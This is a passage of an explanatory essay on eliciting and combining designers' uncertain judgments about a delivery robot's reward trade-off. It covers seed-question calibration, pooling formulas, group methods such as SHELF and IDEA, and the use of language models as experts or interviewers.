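A related complaint is about small samples. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* reports that Robert Clemen, a critic of the model, suggested it probably needs more than ten seed questions to work well.

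That comparison (2020) also points out that extra questions take up experts' time. Nane and Cooke reply that a short test can detect only large differences between experts, but that studies usually find large differences. A short test can therefore help an organiser decide which of several experts to trust, but it is less useful to a team with one designer, who may be only moderately overconfident.

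The newest criticism is that the chi-square calculation assumes the true values are independent, but organisers often ask about the same quantity in several places or periods. If it rains all week, the robot may wait longer than expected at every crossing, so one surprise can make a calibrated designer fail. When Calleo simulated fairly strongly related questions, the share of calibrated experts who failed the test rose from 10% with ten questions to 26% with 30 and 62% with 100.

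Calleo corrects for this by estimating how many independent questions the set is equivalent to. If the 20 questions are equivalent to only ten independent ones, the designer's statistic falls from 12.45 to 6.22 and her accuracy score rises from 0.006 to 0.10. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, sets of 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates are rough. For the political violence study, they ranged from 8 to 15 out of 21 depending on the assumptions.

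Most experts still score poorly after the correction. In 45 published studies, at least some of which are also in Cooke's collection, 75% of the experts scored below 0.05, and 53% still would if each set of questions counted as only half as many. Calleo also points out that when someone's answers are all too low, no formula can determine from one set of true values whether she was biased or a single shared surprise pushed all those values up.

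Finally, the seed questions may differ too much from the question that matters. Cooke and two colleagues found in 1988 that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict their performance in their own field. Organisers therefore take seed questions from the field itself, but good ones are hard to choose. Cooke and colleagues say that in the ice sheet study, agreeing on the best questions took longer than coming up with them. Questions about the robot's crossings and near misses are easy to write, but they test the designer's knowledge of the robot, and she could be calibrated about all of them while still being badly overconfident about what she will want.

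### Seed questions for objectives

No published study seems to score AI designers on seed questions about their own objectives, so the proposals here are untested. The closest work asks experts about the risks of AI, which are matters of fact. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises before they estimate how much language models would help an attacker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares each expert with the group's consensus and warns that all of them might be far from the true value. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), lists calibration against ground truth as a key unresolved challenge.

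The most direct approach is to have the designer predict her own later verdicts. The team could record 50 trips on each of 20 streets she hasn't reviewed, then ask her how many of the 50 she will reject on each street. For one street, she might answer 5, 12 and 25 for her 5%, 50% and 95% points. Once she has watched the footage, the number of trips she rejected on each street is the true value, and the team can score her predictions as before. Someone else should choose the streets. The team should also mix up the trips and hide her predictions so that she can't steer her verdicts towards them.

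Her verdicts are related, so the 20 streets provide less evidence than 20 independent questions would. If she becomes stricter about near misses during the review, she will reject more trips on every street. In the extreme case where all her verdicts depend on *w* alone, the 20 streets amount to one question asked 20 times. Calleo shows that if every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, then however many questions there are, they provide no more evidence than about 15 independent ones. At 0.5, the limit is about seven.

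The team can reduce the overlap by asking about verdicts that depend on different trade-offs, such as blocked ramps, noise at night and late parcels. A company can also ask 30 designers on separate projects to each give a range for their own rate, then count how many of their later judgments fall inside those ranges. These results would be closer to independent, but they would test the designers as a group, because one designer's range for one *w* gives a single hit or miss, however much footage she watches.

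### Answers that change from week to week

The team could also ask the designer how many of her answers will change when she sees the same comparisons again a month later. Two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) give some idea of what she should expect. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. There were 30 participants in one study and 82 in the other, and they made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout changed to make them harder to recognise.

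On controversial pairs, people departed from their own more common answer 10% to 18% of the time on average. In the larger study, they did so at most 1% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed. Few of the changes look like misclicks, because participants in that study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People's answers were less stable on pairs they found difficult.

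Two answers to the same question differ more often than these percentages suggest. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If the robot's designer is similar, and the team shows her 40 difficult pairs of trips twice, about ten of her answers will change. If she had said that no more than four would change, she was overconfident about her consistency.

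In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found rates of 6% to 20%. They also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models differed slightly more as the gap between sessions grew, so some people seem to have changed how they weighed the patients' features. A model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for the most stable people.

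A designer whose verdicts are hard to predict can still be calibrated if she knows this and gives wide ranges. Neither study measured whether people could foresee changes in their own choices. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices over two weeks at most, so a designer reviewing real footage could change her verdicts more or less often than they did.

The reason an answer changes also matters. Suppose the designer rejects a trip she once approved. Her later answer is better evidence of the intended objective if she has noticed a frightened child in the trip, but not if she changed her answer because she is answering late on a Friday. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone can't reliably separate these cases. The team can ask for her reasons. It can also show her each difficult pair several times during the review and take her most common answer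 as the true value.

### Predicting other people's verdicts

The designer may be no better than other people at predicting her own behavior. An article in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes a study in which people predicted how they would act in an upcoming election. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.51 with what they did. Peers who knew five pieces of information about a person's view of the election did almost as well, at 0.48. Room-mates and parents were better than the couple at predicting how long a student romance would last.

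The finding is about correlation rather than calibration, and voting isn't much like reviewing robot footage. It still suggests an easy addition to the test, which is to have a colleague predict the designer's verdicts too. If the colleague's ranges are just as narrow and contain the actual verdicts more often, the designer's self-knowledge is improving her predictions less than she thinks.

The designer can also predict other people's answers, such as what share of 200 pedestrians will find a certain clip acceptable. She can't influence the answers, but the pedestrians' opinions of different clips may still be correlated, so the team should vary the situations and the people it surveys. A designer who fails this test should probably widen her range for *w* too. Passing it is weaker evidence, because she may understand pedestrians well and still not foresee how six weeks of footage will change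 her own mind.

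## Combining the judgments of several designers

A robot often has more than one designer. Anna, the designer who gave 15, 60 and 240 seconds, works with Ben and Carla. Ben used to work on hospital robots, and he gives 80, 120 and 180 seconds for his 5%, 50% and 95% points. Carla, who once ran a courier firm, gives 5, 30 and 180. The learner needs one prior, so the team has to turn the three distributions into one or find a good reason not to.

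The designers' ranges must be about the same number before they can be combined. The interviewer asked Anna what *she* would judge at the end of her review. If all three designers answered that question, each would forecast their own verdict, and it would make little sense to average a forecast of Anna's verdict with a forecast of Ben's. The interviewer should instead ask each of them to forecast the rate that all three will sign off on together after watching the same footage. This assumes for now that they will come to agree, so that they are unsure about one shared objective.

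### Three pooling formulas

Pooling means combining several people's distributions into one by a formula. Give person *i* a weight *a*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to one. A linear pool averages the probabilities that people give to each value of *w*:

p(*w*) = Σ *a*ᵢ pᵢ(*w*)

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities together, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the result by a constant *k* so that the total is one:

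p(*w*) = *k* × Π pᵢ(*w*)^*a*ᵢ

Quantile averaging averages the designers' values in seconds instead of their probabilities. The combined 5% point is the average of everyone's 5% points, and so on for every other percentage.

All three designers' answers fit lognormal curves exactly, so we can calculate each pool in full. The weights here are one third each.

| Method | 5% point | Median | 95% point | Mean | Chance that *w* is above 90 |
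|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 33 | 70 | 200 | 88 | 33% |
| Linear pool | 9 | 80 | 194 | 88 | 45% |
| Logarithmic pool | 55 | 107 | 207 | 116 | 67% |

The methods give similar results for high values of *w* but very different ones for low values. Carla gives a 13% chance that *w* is below 9, Anna gives about 1%, and Ben gives practically none. These average 5%, so the linear pool's 5% point is 9. Nearly all of the probability below that point comes from Carla. Quantile averaging instead takes the mean of the designers' own 5% points, which are 15 for Anna, 80 for Ben and 5 for Carla, and gives 33. Ben's 80 makes up most of the total, so the result barely reflects Carla's low values.

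Quantile averaging also depends on the scale. If the analyst averages the logarithms of the seconds, the scale used to fit the curves, the result is 18, 60 and 198 seconds instead of 33, 70 and 200. The other two methods give the same answer on either scale.

Ben has the most influence on the logarithmic pool because he is the most confident. When everyone's curve is lognormal, each person's influence on the pooled centre is proportional to their precision on the log scale, so Ben has 88% of the influence even with equal weights. The pool puts the chance that *w* is below 15 at less than one in two million, although Anna put it at 5% and Carla at 26%. If Ben had ruled out those values completely, the pool would have ruled them out too, whatever the others said.

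Sometimes one person's near-zero probability should count heavily. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person checks under the first bed and another under the second, and each finds nothing. A linear pool of their probabilities gives the third bed only 49.98%, while a logarithmic pool gives it about 95%. The logarithmic pool does better here because each person's near-zero probability came from looking under the bed.

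The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a billion. Averaging on a logarithmic scale gives about one in 300,000, which nearly ignores the worried expert. But she may well know why people give tiny probabilities and have a good reason for disagreeing. Ben has no direct evidence that rules out low values, because he is forecasting a judgment that nobody has made yet. His near-zero probability for them may be ordinary overconfidence.

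### Is the linear pool too wide?

A linear pool's variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means, so disagreement between the means always widens the pool. In Penn's worked example, two clinicians expect response rates of 30% and 42%, with standard deviations of 8 and 10 points. Their pool has a standard deviation of nearly 11 points, which is larger than either clinician's.

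*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that if people's stated uncertainty matches their actual errors, the linear pool is underconfident, by an amount that grows with their disagreement. It also proves that quantile averaging, though sharper, doesn't preserve calibration either. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, cites a study in which quantile averaging did better than both kinds of pool when the individual forecasts had large biases.

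But most of the experts in Cooke's collection were overconfident, and for them the extra width is useful. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) report that the ranges produced by quantile averaging failed the test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level in 18 of 33 professional studies, and at the 0.1% level in nine of those. Cooke and colleagues explain why with an example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that is as narrow as either expert's and that both consider very unlikely.

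The linear pool seems the safer choice for a prior over objectives because it keeps Carla's low values, which feedback can remove if they are wrong. If the pooling formula has already removed them, it takes a great deal of feedback to bring them back.

None of the three methods will make the team more certain than its members. If Anna, Ben and Carla each give 15, 60 and 240, every formula returns 15, 60 and 240. That is correct if they have watched the same footage, but if each has watched different footage, their agreement is new evidence and the pooled distribution should be narrower. In practice, experts share much of their evidence. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured where the true answers fell within the distributions of 698 experts and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel, which means they tended to miss in the same direction.

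### Weighting by performance

The team could use the combined score from Cooke's classical model to give more weight to designers who did well on seed questions. The best evidence for doing so comes from Cooke and colleagues, who compared weighting schemes on the 580 seed questions in Cooke's 49 studies. To avoid testing the weights on the same questions used to set them, the researchers set the weights on 80% of the questions in each study, scored the resulting pooled judgments on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten questions has 45 splits, each leaving two questions for the test.

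Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about twice in ten million tries. Performance weights did worse on statistical accuracy, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights (a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5), but they scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed earlier, the performance-weighted pools carried about twice as much information as the equal-weighted pools, which roughly means their ranges were half as wide.

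A nuclear regulator may willingly accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for ranges half as wide. This trade-off is less attractive for a reward learner, because a prior that is too narrow is harder to correct with feedback.

The weights can also be unstable. In the 2018 ice sheet study, there were 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 seed questions for setting the weights. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one of these, and for seven of the eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues therefore say that their results validate the method but not any particular set of weights. A swing like that would change the robot's prior a great deal. If Ben gets all the weight, the prior's three points are 80, 120 and 180. If he gets none and the others share it equally, they are about 7, 44 and 215.

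Critics have doubted the method for years. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) questioned whether the weights reward honesty on each question and whether they still help on questions that were not used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be luck. In his reply, Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. The 42 out of 49 is a much better answer than anyone had then, although most such results have come from advocates of the method.

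The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that the tests are too short. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* reports their calculation that detecting a 0.1 difference in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments. Studies often find much larger differences, however. Equal weights also do well in some fields. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), which combines surveys of inflation forecasts, uses equal weights as its benchmark because they are hard to beat in practice.

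Weights seem to help most when a panel includes a very poor forecaster, as *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) also found with panels of language models. With three designers and ten or twenty seed questions, a team can probably identify a very poor forecaster but can't tell whether Anna deserves a weight of 0.4 or 0.3. The team could reasonably leave out anyone who fails badly and weight the rest equally, though even that is risky if the questions tested only knowledge of the robot.

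### Why not just average the best guesses?

Averaging 60, 120 and 30 to get 70 is the quickest method, but it ignores the ranges, and a few extreme guesses can distort the result. In one food safety study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The correct number was 200, but a few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533. When the analysts pooled the experts' whole distributions and took the median, they got close to 200, with or without performance weights.

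Across the 49 studies, the error of the average of the medians was typically 1.46 times that of the median of an equal-weight pool, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement came from pooling distributions, since the equal-weight pool's error was typically only about 13% larger than the performance-weighted pool's.

*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues that adding experts can make an average of their best guesses worse, but helps when they give distributions instead. Experts' best guesses are sometimes wrong by enormous factors, and these errors have fat tails, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to dominate any average. With ordinary errors, averaging more guesses brings the average closer to a stable value, but when the tails are very fat, every large panel is likely to contain a new extreme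 guess that throws the average off again.

The ratios of 1.46 and 1.65 are a fairer guide than the average errors in Cooke's paper of the year before. Over the 49 panels in that paper, averaging best guesses led to an average error of 1,472 times the true value, compared with 3.8 times for equal-weight pools and 2.2 times for performance-weighted ones. But 1,472 is an average of fat-tailed numbers, the kind of figure that Cooke warns against. Dividing by the true value also inflates the error whenever the true value is tiny, and one forecast in Cooke's data was wrong by eight orders of magnitude for a very small quantity.

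Independent work in *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* found milder tails across more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts from 73 data sets. Large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, but under the best-fitting curves, averages still stabilize as more people are added. The paper suggests averaging the mean and the median, which for the three designers are 70 and 60, giving 65. That may be a good single estimate, but a prior also needs a spread.

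### Letting the designers talk

If Ben has misunderstood the question, the group can find that out by talking, but not by applying a formula. SHELF brings the designers together to discuss their judgments. They first give their ranges privately. The facilitator then fits a curve to each, shows the curves to the group and asks people to explain the differences. Ben might describe a patient who fell when a robot startled her, and Carla might point out that most near misses on pavements involve adults who barely look up.

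The facilitator then asks the group what a rational impartial observer would believe about *w* after seeing all the evidence and hearing the whole discussion. The members don't have to agree on *w* themselves. Ben can accept that such an observer would give some weight to Carla's argument without being persuaded by it himself. The group settles on one distribution to represent the observer's beliefs, checks what it implies, and revises it if needed.

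The loudest or most senior person can dominate a group discussion. The Delphi method, which dates from the early 1950s, avoids this by having experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends round the group's answers, and everyone answers again, for as many rounds as the organiser thinks useful. Hanea and colleagues warn that the answers tend to converge without necessarily becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on people seeing each other's reasons as well as their numbers, and misunderstandings are hard to clear up by questionnaire.

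They favour the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). Each person researches the question and makes a first estimate alone. The group then sees everyone's estimates and discusses them with a facilitator, in person or online. Afterwards, each person makes a second, anonymous estimate, and the organiser combines these second estimates with a formula. Because the group doesn't have to reach a consensus, people don't have to pretend to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses the same protocol.

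Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament for US intelligence. Over four years, 150 people answered 155 questions about world events, though nobody answered more than 96. Most people's forecasts were more accurate after the discussion than before. However, no group answered twice without a discussion in between, so answering a second time might have been enough to improve accuracy. People who commented more and shared more sources also scored better, but they may have been more motivated.

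The discussion also narrowed people's ranges, which matters for calibration. People who took a more active part did not narrow theirs noticeably more, so the researchers suspected that merely seeing other people's ranges caused the narrowing. If so, Anna may become more certain after the meeting without having learned anything. The team should keep her first range and score it along with her later one.

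### A head-to-head test

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* is a rare direct test of the two methods. Three medical consultants who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease each answered ten seed questions alone. The researchers pooled these answers with equal weights and with Cooke's weights, which they set for each question using the other nine. The consultants then answered the same questions together using SHELF.

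| Source of the distribution | Quadratic score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Squared error of the median (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF | 0.64 | 34.9 | 18.8 |
| Cooke's weights | 0.50 | 36.3 | 14.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.51 | 37.3 | 26.6 |
| Expert 3 | 0.29 | 40.2 | 24.7 |
| Expert 2 | 0.19 | 45.9 | 26.9 |
| Expert 1 | 0.18 | 48.5 | 2,939.8 |

SHELF did best on both the quadratic and logarithmic scores, which evaluate the whole distribution. All three ways of combining the experts' judgments beat every individual expert on those scores. Equal weights and Cooke's weights performed about equally well, except that Cooke's weights gave better medians.

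The results in the table depend largely on four questions that asked for a number of patients out of 100,000 instead of a percentage. Expert 1's answers to these were very different from the others', perhaps because of the change of scale, but moved closer to them after the group discussion. Cooke's method gave Expert 1 no weight because of these answers. Without the four questions, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight of the three, 0.45. The method may have excluded a good expert because of a misreading that discussion could correct.

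A test with three people and ten questions is too small to settle the matter, and SHELF had an advantage because the experts had already seen the questions. Hanea's guide for organisers calls for well-powered experiments that others can repeat. Until somebody runs them, a team of three designers could sensibly use IDEA with an equal-weight linear pool, which would give them the benefit of discussion and keep a record of who still disagrees.

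### Unsure of one objective, or wanting different things

So far the three designers have been unsure about the same rate, but they may instead want different things. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) separates uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about one's values, and people can disagree about either.

Anna got her 60 seconds by assuming that one near miss in 2,000 ends in injury, accepting 100,000 seconds of delay to prevent one injury, and adding 10 seconds for the fright. Suppose Ben and Carla also accept 100,000 seconds per injury. Ben thinks one near miss in 1,000 ends in injury and adds 20 seconds for the fright, which makes 120 seconds. Carla thinks it is one in 5,000 and adds 10, which makes 30. If hospital records then show that Anna was right about the injury rate, Ben's figure falls to 70 and Carla's rises to 60, because almost all of their disagreement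 was about that rate, which is a factual question.

Now suppose instead that all three accept a one in 2,000 chance of injury and 10 seconds for the fright. Ben would accept 220,000 seconds of delay to prevent an injury, and Carla only 40,000. Their rates are 120 and 30 as before, but no hospital record will resolve their disagreement. SHELF's impartial observer can't resolve it either, because the observer can weigh the evidence about injuries but has no evidence about how many seconds an injury is worth. The interviewer can therefore learn which kind of disagreement she has by splitting *w* into these parts, sharing the evidence, and seeing which differences remain.

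A pooled distribution can't distinguish disagreement among designers from one designer's uncertainty. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla finish their reviews quite certain of different rates, 60, 120 and 30 respectively. An equal linear pool puts a third of the probability on each rate. The learner would receive the same prior if Anna were the only designer and thought the three rates equally likely.

The learner would then treat the designers' disagreement as its own uncertainty and try to resolve it with feedback, and it could become confident in a single rate even though the designers don't share one. Suppose a shortcut saves 90 seconds but causes one near miss, and people with rates of 30, 60 and 120 pick the slow trip 15%, 30% and 70% of the time. If Ben makes ten such comparisons and picks the slow trip seven times, the learner assigns 97% probability to *w* being 120. If Carla had been on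 duty instead and had picked the slow trip once in ten, it would have assigned 74% to 30. Given both sets of answers, it assigns 93% to 60, a rate that neither Ben nor Carla wants.

Existing reward learners often assume that people who disagree are giving noisy reports of a single reward. According to *RewardUQ*, the standard model of human comparisons assumes that one fixed reward function produced all the answers and attributes any inconsistency to label noise. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats different people's ratings as noisy samples of a single reward and makes the system more cautious where they differ. Caution is often sensible where people disagree, but it would be a mistake to treat Ben's 120 as a noisy estimate of 60.

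### Averaging, voting and bargaining

If the designers want different things, the team has to choose how to settle the disagreement. The result of averaging their reward functions depends on how each function is scaled, as it did with one designer's candidate rates, so averaging is less neutral than it looks. For example, if a shortcut saves 65 seconds and causes one near miss, whether its average reward is positive can depend on whether the designers' rewards are expressed in seconds or in near misses.

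| Designer | Preferred *w* | Shortcut's advantage, in seconds of delay | Shortcut's advantage, in near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 30 | +35 | +1.17 |
| Anna | 60 | +5 | +0.08 |
| Ben | 120 | −55 | −0.46 |
| Average | | −5 | +0.26 |

Averaging in seconds counts against the shortcut, while averaging in near misses counts in its favour. When Anna was unsure of her own objective, she could at least say whether a second of delay mattered equally to her under every candidate rate. But neither Ben nor Carla can tell by introspection whether a second matters equally to both of them.

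Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Ben, who wants 120, claims to want 270, the average of the three rates rises from 70 to 120. A proper scoring rule can't discourage this, because there is no true value to score his claim against.

One alternative is to keep the components separate. Penn's software measures how much two people's distributions overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical curves, and advises reporting a disagreement separately when the overlap is low. With their original ranges, the overlap is 0.92 for Anna and Carla, 0.63 for Anna and Ben, and 0.45 for Ben and Carla. The learner can keep a labelled reward function for each designer instead of one combined function, and update only Ben's when Ben answers. The robot could then take a shortcut that scores better under all three functions and ask about the rest, although it might ask rather often.

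Reward models can keep some of this structure even without labels. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) predicts a distribution of rewards for each language model response. On data with repeated human ratings, the predicted distribution more often had several peaks when people disagreed more strongly. The peaks preserve the disagreement, but someone still has to decide how to handle it.

Voting needs no common scale. If each designer prefers rates closer to their own, the median, 60, beats any other rate in a majority vote. Ben also has no reason to exaggerate, since claiming 270 would leave the median at 60. But voting doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and when the designers vote on near misses, ramps and noise together, there may be no package that beats all the others. The result also depends on who votes. If two pedestrians who want a rate of 400 joined the vote, the median would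 rise to 120.

Bargaining does take account of strength of feeling. In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, the parties choose the option with the largest product of gains, each measured from what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose that Ben and Carla would otherwise have to cancel the launch, and that their gains are as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Robot's rate | Ben's gain | Carla's gain | Sum | Product | Sum if Carla's gains are ten times larger |
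|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 101 |
| 60 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 40 | 85 |
| 120 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 18 | 29 |

Multiplying Carla's gains by ten changes the winner under the sum from 60 to 30. Under the product, 60 still wins because every product becomes ten times larger. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* proves that, in this kind of bargaining, clarifying one's values beforehand is expected to leave every party better off, so Ben and Carla have reason to finish their footage reviews before they negotiate.

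Bargaining can also produce agreements that no single value of *w* allows. If Ben cares mostly about schools and hospitals, and Carla about the long residential streets where she used to lose time, the robot can use a high rate near schools and hospitals and a low one on those streets. Both may prefer that to a rate of 60 everywhere. The weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If a cancelled launch would ruin Carla but not bother Ben much, she has far more to gain from any agreement, and Ben can hold out for a rate close to his own.

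## Using language models as experts or interviewers

Training, interviewing and scoring three designers takes weeks, while a language model answers the same questions in seconds. A team could replace Anna as the expert by asking a model to propose a distribution for *w*. It could also keep Anna as the expert and have the model interview her about her distribution, or suggest objectives and reward terms for her to accept or reject.

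### Asking a model for the prior

Most research on model-generated priors concerns regression, which predicts an outcome by giving each feature a weight, much as a reward function does. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) asked language models for a mean and standard deviation for each weight. They had a model rephrase the two halves of a prompt ten times each, used all 100 combinations, and mixed the resulting bell curves into one prior. On one synthetic and five clinical tasks, they compared this prior with a standard bell curve centred on zero. The best evidence comes from private data on urinary infections in people with dementia, which no model had been trained on. There, the elicited prior needed about 15 labels to reach the same peak accuracy as the standard prior, which reached it 220 days later in the study.

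However, a bell curve centred on zero is easy to beat. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) adds stronger baselines, including priors whose width is estimated from the data. One test used New York house sales from May and June 2026, which were too recent for the model to have memorised. With 20 training examples, the model's prior cut the typical prediction error by 10% compared with the standard bell curve, but by only 5.8% compared with the best conventional prior. With 100 examples, the advantage disappeared. On 18 other problems chosen by a fixed rule, the model's prior clearly helped on six and did at least 8.8% worse on four.

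Language models' stated uncertainty is less trustworthy than their central estimates. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth between 9% and 44% of the time, and more reasoning didn't reliably help. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, got more mixed results with older models, which were overconfident about company finance and health but underconfident about jobs. They found the models' priors about as accurate as estimates from five data points. Changing the question format, for example by asking for quantiles instead of a mean and standard deviation, made little difference, although format matters a good deal for people.

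Seed questions can correct a model's ranges, just as they can correct a designer's. Hobor and colleagues used some of their questions to work out how much to widen the ranges, and coverage on the rest was then close to 95%. They report widening the ranges two to five times, but their formula adds that multiple of the original width on each side, so the ranges became four to ten times as wide. The team can therefore give the model Anna's 20 seed questions and score it as one more expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* likewise tries models as estimators only after checking them against human experts.

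As with Anna herself, passing shows knowledge of crossings and waiting times, but not of how she will judge a near miss. Zou and Liu also gave a model three problems from physics and economics without stating the formulas. The model got the sign of every relevant weight right and gave irrelevant features a weight of zero, but the sizes of the weights were off. Anna already knows that near misses are bad, but she is unsure how large their weight should be.

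A less ambitious use of language models is to translate a person's stated belief into a distribution, as in *LLM-Prior* (2025) and *LLM-BI* (2025). In one *LLM-BI* test, the results nearly matched those from hand-written priors, but the test used 100 data points, enough to hide any small difference between the priors. If Anna says "about a minute, but it could be four", a model can suggest a lognormal curve, and she can check its 5% and 95% points.

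### Twenty samples are not twenty experts

Asking a model the same question 20 times is a poor substitute for consulting a panel. Zou and Liu found that the average of 20 answers was no closer to the truth than one answer. The errors of different answers correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, even when the researchers rephrased the prompt or switched to another company's model.

Suppose each of twenty answers for *w* has a median of 60 seconds and Anna's log-scale spread of 0.84. A logarithmic pool whose weights add up to one would leave the spread alone. But some schemes give every answer a full weight of one, which adds up their precisions as if the errors were independent. The spread then falls to

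0.84 / √20 = 0.19

and the 90% range narrows from 15–240 seconds to 44–82. If any two errors actually correlate at 0.95, the spread of the average is

0.84 × √(0.95 + 0.05/20) = 0.82

which gives a range of about 16 to 231 seconds. The twenty answers are worth 1.05 independent ones. More samples make the mistake worse, because the pooled range keeps shrinking around whatever error the answers share.

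Much of the shared error in Zou and Liu's tests arose because the models gave each feature's effect on its own, when the regression needed its effect with the other features held fixed. Houses with more bathrooms, for instance, sell for more partly because they are bigger. In a reward, the same confusion would count complaints twice if a model's figure for a near miss included the harm from complaints and complaints also had their own term.

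Using different models helps in some tasks. In *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026), models predicted which sentences readers would highlight. Averaging two samples from one model added almost nothing, but combining seven models with each sentence's position on the page beat the best earlier single model. Zou and Liu found high correlations between models from different companies too, but they ran most of their tests on one small model and didn't measure how much the strongest models' errors overlap. Until someone measures this, a team should count all its language models as roughly one expert.

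### Letting a model ask the questions

A model can interview Anna without knowing what she wants, as long as it knows what to ask. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, ran an experiment with 388 people. In some groups, GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes, then predicted which articles they would read, when they would excuse stealing bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. In six of ten comparisons, these predictions were better than those it made from a paragraph people had written about their own preferences. One person's written description failed in the same way draft rewards do. The person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

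That experiment shows that questions can help, but not that questions chosen by a model work better than a fixed questionnaire. Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested this in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*. A model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour, and another model used the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. Twenty-six people answered both follow-up questions tailored to them and four fixed ones. Accuracy was 40.2% with the tailored questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

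Across all 46 people, a model given the full interview transcripts was right 40.0% of the time, about the same as a model that knew nothing about the person (39.2%) or always guessing the most common answer (40.7%). For 85% of the errors, an audit found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's real choice over the alternatives. The interviewer had asked about people's lives in general, which did help a model guess their personality types. An interviewer that asks Anna how she feels about risk may get a description of her that is just as accurate and just as useless, so it should ask her about trips instead.

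Which trips? Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, leave that choice to probability theory. One of their rules picks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer will reduce uncertainty. For a comparison of two trips, this equals

gain = H(answer) − Σ p(*w*) × H(answer given *w*)

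where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The second term removes the unpredictability that comes from Anna's own inconsistency, which says nothing about *w*.

Her rough prior puts probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on rates of 20, 60 and 180. When the shortcut saves 90 seconds, she has a 40% chance of picking the slow trip, and the gain is 0.97 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits (from unrounded figures). When it saves 40 seconds, the gain is 0.92 − 0.73 = 0.19 bits. The interviewer should therefore start with the 90-second shortcut, update the prior on her answer, and recalculate the gains before choosing the next question.

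Bose and colleagues tested their method on simulated users with different tastes in how an assistant explains things, and scored the assistant's replies. On their scale, a reply written without knowing the user's tastes scores 0, and one written with full knowledge of them scores 100.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask good questions | 25 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask them | 69 |
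| No questions, assume average tastes | 76 |
| Five questions chosen by the Bayesian method | 81 |

Most of the benefit came from knowing what people usually want and which tastes go together. The prompted model had no such data, so its low score doesn't prove that it asks bad questions. Choosing questions adaptively instead of at random saved only about one question per user. Real designers are also less consistent than simulated users. A company with records of earlier designers' rates would probably gain more from them than from a better interviewer.

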